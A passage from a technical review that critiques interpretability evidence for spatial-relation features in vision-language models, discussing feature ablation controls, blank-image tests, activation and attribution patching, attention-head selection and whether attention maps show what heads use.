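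Removing any one of three further features, all for "above" or "on top of", lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The effect for feature 15870 is large, since removing that one direction, out of some 32,000 in the layer's dictionary, makes the model wrong on 53 more of the 341 captions (15.5%). Results on the smallest sets need more caution, because the drop for "at the back of" is only five or six captions.

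The model evidently uses these directions, but the ablation doesn't show what information they carry. To judge the caption "The cup is above the bottle", the model needs both the relation in the image and the relation named in the caption. Removing a direction that encoded only the word "above" would therefore also lower accuracy on these captions, and it would barely change accuracy on general questions, because few of them ask whether one object is above another.

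The choice of test captions probably enlarges the effect. Naghashyar and colleagues tested each feature on the inputs that activated it most, where removing it has the largest effect. A test set of all the "above" captions in VSR, fixed before anyone looked at the activations, would give a fairer estimate. The tables also cover only top features, so they don't show how much a typical one of the 711 contributes.

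Random features are a weak control. With only 50 features active at a token, a random feature is nearly always inactive. If its direction is unrelated to y, a vector with 4,096 entries, ablating it removes a component only about 1/64 (1/√4096) as long as y. The change should therefore be near zero whatever the tested feature represents. Better controls would be features that are just as active on the same captions but seem to represent something else, such as the objects.

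Song and colleagues used more demanding controls when they tried to reverse models' answers by adding location directions at the object names. They compared these directions with random ones of equal length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions for the other spatial axis. The true directions reversed up to 75%, 94% and 88% of answers in three VLMs given images, while the controls had much weaker effects.

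Naghashyar and colleagues tested each feature on its own relation and on general questions, but never on other relations, so their results don't establish their conclusion that switching off a single feature can selectively disable spatial reasoning. Removing the "above" feature might harm performance on "left of" just as badly, which would mean the feature concerns spatial comparison in general. Or it might harm "below" but not "left of", which would suggest a feature for the vertical axis. A table with the ablated features as rows and the VSR relations as columns would distinguish these cases. Removing a true "above" feature would cause large drops only in the columns for "above" and close synonyms.

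### The blank-image test

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on the image is to remove the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* for fourteen VLMs with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective, first with the photograph and then with a grey rectangle of the same size. Liao and colleagues also tested their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a real photograph from a different question.

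The table gives that model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two opposite answers. Chance is 50%.

| Axis | Correct image | Grey image | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above/below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front/back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The model uses the image to tell left from right, since its accuracy falls to chance without it. For above and below, removing the image makes no difference to accuracy. For front and back, the model scores well below chance with the image and close to chance without it, so it picks up a real depth cue but reads it backwards. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models, except that a few small ones were near chance even on left and right, and mostly the larger models reversed depth.

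Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, support the result for left and right with a different method. They left every pixel in place and mirrored only the codes that tell the image encoder where each patch is. Three VLMs then gave the answer they had given for a flipped image on 84% to 93% of left-right questions. Some of this effect is due to disruption, because other rearrangements of the codes also changed many answers.

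On vertical questions with no picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right about 99% of the time when the answer was "above" and 40% when it was "below". Liao and colleagues describe this as a default to "above", but a fixed default can't be the whole explanation. A model that always answered "above" would score 100% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, and this one reached 70%. The additional accuracy must come from the question, presumably from the names of the objects, since a lamp, for example, is usually above a table.

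This complicates any claim to have found an "above" feature, because the usual evidence would have supported it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, recovered the correct vertical answer 94% of the time, against 85% for left and right. Amplifying the vertical direction raised the model's share of correct answers from 59% to 79%. But the same intervention raised it by 19 points with a grey image, almost as much as with the photograph. A direction can therefore predict and change the answer without carrying information from the image. An "above" feature could likewise become active because the question mentions a lamp and a table.

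If LLaVA-MORE also reverses front and back, its "in front of" feature might respond to the model's wrong answer rather than to the scene. A label based on captions the model misjudged would then be the opposite of what the images show.

Neither result necessarily holds for LLaVA-MORE, which was not among the fourteen models. The outcome also depends on the task. On What'sUp, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% at telling "on" from "under" but 47.6% when given the wrong photograph, so it was using the image. It did equally well on "in front of" and "behind" in that dataset. On the height questions in another benchmark, 3DSRBench, it scored 56% with or without the image.

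VSR's matched photographs offer some protection against guessing from names. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found that the text alone predicts the labels of its left-right captions only 50.1% of the time. If that is also true of "above", the accuracy that LLaVA-MORE lost in the ablation depended on the image. But the feature could still have contributed only information about the word in the caption.

The features therefore need their own blank-image test, and Naghashyar and colleagues already have most of the data for it from the average-token runs in their attribution patching. They report head scores from these runs but not how much the feature's own activation changed. If feature 15870 stays equally active without the image, it is responding to the question. If its activation collapses, it depends on something in the image, and swapped pairs could then show whether it depends on the relation.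 Since an average token is unlike anything the model normally receives, a run with the wrong photograph would be a useful second check.

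## Whether the head in the picture drives the feature

Suppose that feature 10748 of layer 15 does respond when one object is in front of another. The heatmaps for this feature show heads such as L13H1, one of 512 heads in layers 0 to 15 whose output can reach the feature. Many of those heads may attend to the same two objects, including some that contribute nothing to the feature, so bright patches on those objects can't show that L13H1 contributes. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the head does and measure the effect on the feature.

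### Patching one head

Activation patching does this with two runs of the model. The clean run uses an input that activates the feature, and the corrupt run uses an altered input that should activate it less. The experimenter saves a head's output from the corrupt run, then repeats the clean run with the saved output in place of the head's own and lets the later layers recompute. If a is the head's clean value, a′ its corrupt value and M the quantity of interest, the head's effect is

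Δ = M(a′) − M(a).

If M falls when L13H1 alone has its corrupt value, then L13H1 drives the feature on that input, at least in part.

Naghashyar and colleagues set M to the dot product of the residual stream and the feature's decoder direction. M usually rises and falls with the feature's activation, but the activation depends on the SAE's encoder and is zero below a threshold, so a head can raise M without making the feature fire.

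One can also patch in the other direction, inserting the clean value into the corrupt run and measuring how much M recovers. The two directions can give different results. Suppose one head supplies the cup's position and another the bottle's, and the feature needs both: s = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), where both heads are at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run. Corrupting either head in the clean run lowers s from 1 to 0, so each gets full credit, but restoring either head alone in the corrupt run leaves s at 0, so neither gets any. If both heads carry the same information and one is enough, the results are reversed. A relation feature plausibly needs information about two objects, so a search that only restores heads could miss the ones that drive it.

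An exhaustive search takes one run per head, or 512 runs per input for a feature in layer 15. For smaller components, the number of runs becomes prohibitive. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient ∇M(a), which lists how fast M changes as each entry of a changes. By Taylor's theorem,

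M(a′) = M(a) + (a′ − a)·∇M(a) + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a).

If the change in a is small, or if M is nearly a straight line between the two values, the higher terms are negligible. Dropping them leaves

Δ ≈ (a′ − a)·∇M(a).

One backward pass, the computation that supplies gradients in training, gives ∇M for every head. The estimate needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads there are.

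Naghashyar and colleagues compute two versions:

- **Method A:** (corrupt − clean) · gradient in the clean run
- **Method B:** (clean − corrupt) · gradient in the corrupt run

Method A estimates how much M would change if the head's corrupt value entered the clean run. Method B estimates how much it would change if the clean value entered the corrupt run. Neither is reliable when M bends between the two values, as a small example shows. Let

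s = max(0, 2h + 0.5 − 1),

where h is the head's output, 0.5 comes from other heads, and 1 is a threshold that the sum must exceed. Let h be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run.

| | s | Gradient of s | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, from the clean run | 1.5 | 2 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 | −1.5 |
| Method B, from the corrupt run | 0 | 0 | (1 − 0) × 0 = 0 | +1.5 |

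Method A overstates the effect by a third because it assumes that s keeps falling below the threshold. Method B measures no effect because the sum in the corrupt run is 0.5 below the threshold, so a tiny increase in h leaves the feature off, although the full increase switches it on.

The dot product in the actual study has no threshold, and a head's output is added to the residual stream, so a gradient estimate is exact for that direct route. But L13H1 can also affect layer 15 through the feed-forward networks and attention heads in between, which are nonlinear. Naghashyar and colleagues also describe taking gradients with respect to the heads' queries and keys, so every route, including the direct one, passes through the head's own softmax, which is nonlinear too.

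Kramár and colleagues found many of the worst errors at the softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens with attention scores of 8 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.9997. If the corruption lowers its score to 0, the weight drops to 0.5, but the gradient at the starting point is so small that the estimated drop is only 0.003. An important head can therefore have an estimated importance near zero.

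The scores are also limited because they use queries and keys but not values. A head that read from the same patches in both runs but copied different content from them would get a low score, even if the feature depended on that head.

Kramár and colleagues propose a variant, AtP*, with two fixes. It computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the later steps. It also repeats the estimate, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero. It does this because a head's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, and a small error in either then hides a large effect.

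Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupt and clean inputs. The usual version is *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes as a way to reduce the saturation problem. In the worked example, the gradients at h = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 0, 2, 2 and 2, and their average is 1.5, the correct value.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that repairs like those in AtP* are insufficient because most of the error comes from how the whole network after the patched component responds. They estimate the leading error term, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the table of second derivatives of M. Dividing the term's size by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate.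 Adding the term in five small steps between the two activation values cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, the language model inside LLaVA-MORE, so the correction is practical for models of the size that matters here. The reliability score would not reveal the error in the worked example, though, because a sharp corner has no curvature on either side.

### The heads that both methods select

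Methods A and B agree on L13H1 and L13H18 for the two later features and on L5H17 for "above". Two random choices of three heads out of 512 would share a head less than 2% of the time, so this agreement is not luck. But the methods don't confirm each other independently, because both multiply a gradient by the same difference between clean and corrupt values, which favours any head whose queries and keys change a lot when the image is removed.

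The two methods disagree about L12H12. Method A ranks it first for "at the back of" and second for "in front of", but Method B doesn't put it in the top three for either. Method B may be missing a head that drives these features, as it did in the worked example, or Method A may be overstating the head's effect. Patching L12H12 alone would show which.

Naghashyar and colleagues suggest that Method B is the more reliable of the two because its rankings are sharper and its heatmaps cleaner, but neither reason is convincing. A method that gives zero to every head behind an unmet threshold would also produce a sharp ranking. And if we trust a ranking because its heatmaps are clean, we can't use that ranking as independent evidence that the heatmaps show the right heads.

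Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a first filter, then applying real activation patching to the top-scoring heads to remove any that scored high by mistake. Testing the top ten heads for each of three features, on 50 exemplars per feature, would take 1,500 patched runs, a small job for a model of this size. Naghashyar and colleagues report only attribution scores. Their evidence makes L13H1 and L13H18 good candidates for driving the two later features, but it doesn't yet establish that they do.

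### What the corruption removes

Even exact patching measures only the effect of the difference between the two inputs. The average tokens in the study's corrupt run suppress spatial information, as Naghashyar and colleagues intended, but they also remove the cup, the bottle, their colours and the room. If the feature happens to be more active when there is a cup, a head may score high because it carries the information that a cup is present. A high score shows that the head carries some image content the feature depends on, but not that this content is spatial.

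A better corrupt input for this purpose would be the other half of a swapped pair, with the cup and the bottle exchanged. A head that only encodes which objects are present would then have nearly the same output in both runs and score close to zero.

The swap does not completely isolate the relation. The output of a head that encodes the cup's height in the image would also change, even if that output does not depend on the bottle. To separate location from relation, the experimenter needs another pair of images, with both objects higher in the second image but the cup still above the bottle.

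| What the head carries | Average tokens | Objects exchanged | Both objects moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cup and a bottle | changes | same | same |
| How high the cup is | changes | changes | changes |
| The cup is above the bottle | changes | changes | same |

The last row is the pattern to look for. With average tokens alone, all three kinds of head look alike.

Researchers have already used corruptions of this kind, though mostly on groups of tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) patches activations between runs on an image and its mirror-swapped version. Song and colleagues patched between scenes with two objects' positions swapped, and between questions with the target and reference object swapped. They counted how often inserting clean vectors into the corrupt run restored the model's preference for the clean answer.

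When the corruption exchanged the objects, the image tokens mattered most in the early layers, the object names in the question mattered in the middle layers, and the last token mattered in the late layers. When it exchanged the question, patching the image tokens had almost no effect, as the causal mask guarantees, and the object names and the last token accounted for nearly all of the effect. The same model thus appears to rely on different components depending on the corruption, so an attribution score is hard to interpret without knowing which corruption was used.

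*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate version to single heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Each image is a row of panels with a shape and a letter in each, and the model has to name the letter inside a given shape, such as the star. The two runs differ in both image and question, and the researchers arranged them so that the model gives one letter if the patch carries the location of the requested panel, another if it carries the request itself, and a third if it copies the finished answer.

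The researchers patched all 1,152 heads one at a time and chose 16 in layers 15 to 21. Patching these 16 together at the word for the shape changed the answer to the letter at the other run's location in 85.9% of cases. Patching 16 random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1%. The researchers ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, used another 100 to choose how many to keep, and measured the final figures on 500 new pairs.

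The task involves finding a panel, not judging a relation, but the design would suit relation features well. For L13H1, one could build pairs of images with "in front of" and "at the back of" swapped, patch the head at the text positions, and measure the activation of feature 10748. Layer 13 has only 31 other heads, so the comparison could include all of them, which would make it a much more demanding test than the study's pictures of bottom-ranked heads.

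### Choosing heads by where they look

A reader who accepts L13H1 because its map is bright on the right objects is using attention to decide which heads matter. Many researchers select heads this way. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) examines how much the details of the method affect which heads are selected, and whether the model needs the selected heads.

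They ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their average attention to a region that the question concerns. The images were strips of six panels. The researchers varied three choices, which gave twelve rankings:

- the question, which either gave a panel's number ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.")
- the reading position, which was the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the words of the model's answer
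- the images, which were comic panels or photographs

They kept the top 100 heads from each ranking. When they split the data for one ranking in two, the halves agreed on 96 to 99 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in common, and changing the type of question left 55. Changing the reading position left 49, so about half of the heads that seem to attend to the right region from one token drop out of the top 100 from another. Two random sets of 100 would share about nine. Since Naghashyar and colleagues don't state their reading position, a reader can't tell whether L13H1 would look as good from a different one.

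Kadir and Sonntag then tested each set of heads in two ways. To measure necessity, or how much the model relies on the heads' access to the image, they blocked the set's attention to all image tokens while the model answered a four-choice question about what a photograph showed. They measured the drop in the probability of the correct letter and subtracted the drop for an unrelated photograph, which gives the heads no useful information.

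Steerability measures how much redirecting the heads' attention changes the answer. The model saw four photographs in a two-by-two grid. The researchers directed the heads' attention to the photograph that matched the correct letter, then to one that matched a wrong letter, and recorded the difference in the probability of the correct letter. A score of 1 would mean complete control, and a negative score means steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

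| Question | Reading position | Necessity (comics / photographs) | Steerability (comics / photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| panel number | last token | −0.009 / −0.002 | −0.003 / 0.159 |
| panel number | answer words | 0.017 / 0.038 | 0.033 / 0.073 |
| panel number | question words | 0.043 / 0.036 | 0.139 / 0.169 |
| named object | last token | 0.002 / −0.002 | −0.303 / −0.132 |
| named object | answer words | 0.030 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.102 |
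| named object | question words | 0.116 / 0.126 | 0.173 / 0.148 |

Only the two sets in the bottom row are clearly necessary after correction for the number of tests. They scored 0.116 and 0.126, while random sets with the same number of heads in each layer averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and each scored higher than all 250 of its random sets. But even the stronger set is only partly necessary. Blocking it lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model usually still answered correctly without those heads.

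The 100 heads that attend most to the image scored −0.002. Blocking their attention to the image did the model no measurable harm, even though these heads would show the most attention on a heatmap. Five other sets of heads, chosen to cause as much damage as possible, scored at most 0.025, so general disruption doesn't explain the loss either.

Kadir and Sonntag also blocked the strongest set of heads at only some text positions. Blocking it only at the words of the question and the answer options gave 0.140, as much as blocking it everywhere, while blocking it only at the last token gave 0.000. In this model, the image information that these heads supply therefore enters through the words of the question, and a map from the last token would show something the answer doesn't depend on.

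This won't hold for every VLM. In Qwen3.5-9B, a set of heads chosen from the last token scored 0.223 on a broader collection of questions, about the same as the other sets. The main test also uses questions about what is in a photograph, so a head that matters only for spatial relations could score zero on it.

In the steering tests, however, no chosen set steered the model significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The set with the highest necessity scored 0.148 on steering, and its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, so a researcher who compares a chosen set with only one random set could find the chosen set much better or much worse.

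The strength of the intervention probably explains much of this. Following earlier work, Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores of the tokens in one photograph and subtracted 10,000 from those in the others. After softmax, the head gives all its attention to the one photograph and none to the text, so any head will copy something from that photograph, whatever it normally does.

Adding and subtracting 3 is gentler. A head that normally gives 2% of its attention to the image, spread evenly over the four photographs, would give about 9% to the chosen one. In a small pilot at this strength, the two most necessary sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Five random sets for each are too few to prove that the chosen heads are special, but the results suggest that the failure at full strength is partly due to the test.

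In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel of a comic strip in turn and selected as "gaze heads" the 100 heads whose attention from the last token best followed the panel being asked about. When they forced these heads to attend to a chosen panel, the model's answer described that panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads did not redirect the answer.

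Kadir and Sonntag point out that this comparison used a single random set, from layers 20 to 35, and that a language model judged the answers and had to pick a panel every time. In their own tests, heads chosen by the same method had a necessity of about zero and steered no better than random sets (first row of the table). Their task was different, with photographs and fixed answer letters, so these tests don't show that the 83.1% is wrong. At the gentler strength, the gaze heads from comics beat all five random sets. The result shows that a set of heads can follow the right part of an image, and even redirect a description, without the model needing them to recognize what is there.

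Gandikota and Bau also ran their intervention on two earlier lists of heads, including the localization heads that Kang and colleagues chose by total attention and spatial entropy. Only 13 heads were in the top 100 of all three lists. In the later study of shapes and letters, Gandikota and colleagues found that heads selected by patching retrieved the content of the right panel better than heads selected by attention.

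Naghashyar and colleagues selected L13H1 by attribution, which is a better starting point than attention. If heads that attend strongly to the right objects are often unnecessary, a heatmap showing that L13H1 attends to them adds little evidence that it drives the feature. Blocking L13H1's attention to the image and measuring the feature would provide much stronger evidence. Blocking a single head may not visibly change the final answer, since other heads can compensate, but the effect on the feature should be easier to detect.

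### Locating objects and relating them

A head can also be necessary for answering a spatial question without helping to represent the relation itself. The model has to locate the cup and the bottle before it can compare their positions, and the heads that locate them would have clear attention maps and might well pass a necessity test.

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified heads for eight functions, including two they call "spatial perception" and "relational reasoning". They broke spatial questions into simpler steps, labelled each step with the functions it requires, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from the heads' outputs. Removing the heads that contributed most to the "spatial perception" label reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on those steps to 53%, compared with 76% when random heads were removed. The model evidently needs these heads, but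 their function is less clear, because the classifier could recognize a spatial step from the wording of the question alone.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, compared the two tasks directly, with activation patching on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. For the clean run they used a photograph of two household objects. For the corrupt run they erased the target object and filled the gap with background. They then inserted each head's clean output at the text positions into the corrupt run, and calculated

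(L_corrupt − L_patched) / (L_corrupt − L_clean),

where L is a measure of how improbable the model finds the correct answer. A value of 1 means that the head restores everything that the erasure took away, and 0 means that it restores nothing. Liu and colleagues did this once with a question that asked for the target's coordinates and once with a yes/no question about its relation to the other object.

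The important heads for the two tasks were in the early to middle layers in both versions of LLaVA-1.5 and somewhat later in Qwen2.5-VL, but they were mostly different heads. The top ten for coordinates and the top ten for relations shared three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and two each in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. That is far more than the 0.1 or so expected by chance, so the tasks do share some mechanisms. The top 50 for each task shared three, seven and three heads in the three models, where chance would give two or three. This suggests that the lower part of each ranking is largely noise. Most heads had values near zero.

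Removing heads separated relations from coordinates less clearly. Accuracy on relations fell fastest when Liu and colleagues removed the heads with the highest scores for relations, but it also fell sharply when they removed those with the highest scores for coordinates. Relations therefore depend on some of the same information about objects as coordinates do, even though different heads have the largest individual effects.

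Erasing the target removes the object along with its position, so some of the "relation" heads may only encode the object's presence. Using average tokens has the same weakness. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also a poor model for studying spatial reasoning. It chose the right relation out of four only 25% of the time, no better than guessing, although the patching used an easier yes/no question and only pairs the model initially got right. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was right 96% of the time, showed the same small overlap.

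L13H1 could belong to either group. It scores high for opposite relations, and its maps are bright on whichever objects the question mentions, as one would expect of a head that locates objects. In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, most of the leading heads for locating objects were not among the leading heads for the relation.

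## Whether attention shows what the head took from the image

Even if patching confirmed that L13H1 drives the "in front of" feature, it would not show which part of the image the head used. Using the heatmap to identify that part assumes that a large attention weight means a large contribution (premise 3) and that the image token for a patch of the cup contains what is visible there (premise 4).

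### Weight times value

If W is the product of a head's value and output matrices, a token with vector x and attention weight α adds

αxW

to the residual stream at the reading position. A heatmap shows only α. If α is 0.6 and xW has length 0.1, the token adds a vector of length 0.06. If α is 0.1 and xW has length 3, the token adds a vector of length 0.3. The patch with the weight of 0.6 looks six times as bright on the heatmap but contributes only a fifth as much.

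Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this weighted vector instead of the weight alone. For a claim about a feature, even the length is not enough, because the feature's activation depends on how far the added vector points in the feature's direction. Suppose a head reads from three patches:

| Patch | Weight | Length of xW | Length added | Cosine with the feature's direction | Amount added along that direction |
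|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The cup is the brightest patch on the heatmap, but the wall adds the longest vector and the bottle raises the feature's activation the most. A patch can also lower the activation by adding a vector that points against the feature's direction, and neither the attention weight nor the vector's length would show this.

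For L13H1 and feature 10748, the last column is the relevant one. Calculating it takes little compute because the model computes the value vectors in the same pass as the attention weights, but it covers only the head's direct effect on the feature.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights mean before VLMs of this kind existed. In the 2010s, many language systems used a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Papers often coloured the high-weight words in the text as an explanation of the output.

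In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. Their main model used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned it into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

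Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across datasets and classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention weights and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention weights and the effect of deleting a word. Shuffling the weights 100 times for each text barely changed the prediction in many cases, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction almost unchanged often found some close to the mathematical maximum of difference. For one hostile film review, the model's own weights highlighted "waste", but another set that highlighted "was" gave the same score.

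There were exceptions. When the model judged from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words are almost enough to decide it. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth, that unimportant words may add noise to τ, and that the model might never produce the alternative weights by itself.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased vectors at the attention layer and measured the effect. They found that the attention weights were "only noisy predictors" of how much even these vectors mattered. This is closer to a test of premise 3 because it compares the weights with the importance of the attention layer's inputs, regardless of how earlier layers changed the words.

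Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model and not only weights altered by hand. They proposed four tests:

- replacing the learned weights with uniform ones, as a baseline
- measuring how much the weights vary between training runs with different random seeds
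- putting fixed weights from a trained model into a simple diagnostic model
- training a complete model to use different weights while making the same predictions

Alternative weights existed but performed poorly in the diagnostic model, which suggests that the original weights contained task information the alternatives lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for explanation.

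*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical question: why use attention to score input tokens faithfully by importance when many saliency methods were designed to do that? The question also applies to heatmaps of relation features, although a researcher may still want to know where a particular head attends, which a saliency method does not show.

Jain and Wallace's diagnosis of the problem applies to LLaVA-MORE, although none of the numbers from this dispute transfer directly. They studied networks with one attention layer just before the output, whereas L13H1 is one of 1,024 heads and many layers of processing follow it. In a BiLSTM, the vector for one word can contain information about every other word, so attention to a position is not necessarily attention to the word at that position. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, the average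 τ with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, so attention was a much better guide to the input when each position contained only its own word. This bears on premise 4 because image tokens also contain information from outside their own patches.

### Bright patches that contribute almost nothing

VLMs provide a clear case of large weights on small values. Language models place a lot of attention on a few tokens with little meaning, called attention sinks, such as the start-of-text marker or a full stop. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *See What You Are Told* that some image tokens behave the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few irrelevant patches were bright whether the reading position was "knife" or "cup".

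Like the start-of-text marker, these image tokens have extreme values in entries 1415 and 2533 of their 4,096-entry vectors. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of the two values by the root mean square of all the entries and count the token as a sink if the result is at least 20. At that threshold, the larger entry accounts for 20²/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length.

To test whether the sinks matter, they blocked the text tokens' attention to them. The model performed about as well as before, while blocking attention to the same number of random image tokens clearly harmed performance. They also calculated the length of αxW for each token. The sinks contributed much less than other image tokens despite their high attention weights, so premise 3 fails for them.

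Sinks lie mostly in the background, but so do most image tokens. On the Pascal VOC dataset, 90.5% of sinks fell outside the labelled objects, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. On COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. The remaining 6% to 10% of sinks fell on an object, where a reader could easily mistake one for a meaningful bright patch. Sinks appear in the early layers and persist to the last, so a map from layer 13 can contain them.

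Changing the question is a simple and effective test for sinks, because a sink stays bright whatever the text. When Naghashyar and colleagues tested head L13H1 with unrelated questions, the relevant regions stopped lighting up, so their brightness did not come from sinks.

Sinks also distort the colour scale. If a sink has a weight of 0.30 and a patch of the cup has 0.03, that patch appears at about a tenth of full brightness after rescaling. Excluding the sinks before choosing the scale is reasonable if the caption mentions it.

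Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including text sinks, to the other image tokens, but only in heads that already gave most of their image attention to non-sink tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMVP, a benchmark of visual details, rose from 3.3 to 9.3, and most other gains were much smaller. When they did the same in every head, the model scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. A likely reason is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute puts them on a sink, from which it copies little. A very bright patch can therefore mean that the head is taking almost nothing from the image.

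### Attention as a guide to heads and to patches

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared attention with heads' measured contributions in ten VLMs. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph. To cut a head off from the image, they replaced the keys and values of the image tokens with averages from 100 other images. Cutting off a single head usually had little effect. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the correct answer's score.

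They therefore cut off a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each photograph, and fitted the equation

score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

to the results. Here x₁ is 1 if head 1 is intact and 0 if it is cut off, and θ₁ is that head's estimated contribution. On combinations that they had held back from the fitting, the equation explained at least 77% of the variation in the score on average in every model. The method is expensive, at about 0.8 hours of GPU time per photograph for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

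A head's contribution did not correlate significantly with its total attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing. This agrees with Kadir and Sonntag's finding that the model didn't need the heads that attended most to the image.

The result for patches was more favourable. Kim and colleagues kept only the important heads and text positions, then estimated each image token's contribution in the same way. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these contributions correlated with attention at 0.70, so attention accounts for about half of their variation (0.70² = 0.49). Many patches with high attention contributed little, and a few background patches contributed a lot.

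For this comparison, Kim and colleagues weighted each head by its contribution and each reading position by its importance before adding up the maps, whereas most heatmaps show raw attention. The 0.70 therefore applies to heads and reading positions that are known to matter. If patching confirmed that L13H1 drives a feature, and someone established the right reading position, the head's heatmap would probably be a fair guide to the image patches it used.

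The right token position to examine may depend on the question. In Kim and colleagues' task, nearly all the image information went to the label that opens the model's turn and the colon after it. Letting only these tokens receive it preserved 97.7% of the score that the important heads gave in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The words of the question received almost none, but in Kadir and Sonntag's test of Qwen3-VL-8B they were the main entry point for image information. Both the models and the tasks differ. "Is the cup in front of the bottle?" names two objects for the model to look up, unlike "What is the main object in the image?"

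Attention can also do well when researchers combine it across a whole network. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) studied vision transformers trained to classify images. CLIP uses the same type of network as its encoder. For each head position, they multiplied the attention tables of successive layers and kept only unusually high values. They then tested whether the highlighted patches affected the classifier's output. In an insertion test, the experimenter restores an image piece by piece, starting with the patches that the map ranks highest. If the map is good, the model's confidence recovers quickly.

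On photographs of Mexican buildings, their maps scored 0.867 out of 1, and a version that also used gradients scored 0.878. Plain attention rollout, which averages the heads before multiplying, scored 0.848. AttnLRP, a method that traces contributions backwards through the network, scored 0.552. The attention maps' scores varied by about 0.08 to 0.09 from image to image, so the differences among them are small by comparison. These results count against dismissing attention altogether. But the maps combine every layer and head, and they explain a classification, so the results are weak evidence about the map of a single head.

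### What an image token contains

Because the encoder mixes information across patches, an image token may contain information from anywhere in the image. The language model mixes the tokens further, but its causal mask prevents each token from taking in information from later ones. For example, a bottle's token can take in information from a cup further left in the same row, but not the reverse.

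Han and colleagues found a CLIP feature, which they call "despair", that was most active at a patch of bare floor. When they used AttnLRP to trace its activation back to the input, the patches that caused it showed spilled pills. The feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. A map of where the feature fires would highlight the floor. If a language-model head read that floor token to get this information, its attention heatmap would highlight the floor too.

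To check such traces, Han and colleagues ran insertion tests that measured the feature's activation. They started from a blank image and added patches, either in order of the feature's activation or in order of attribution (estimated contribution). The attribution order restored the feature faster at every layer they tested. It helped a little even for features whose activation was on the right object.

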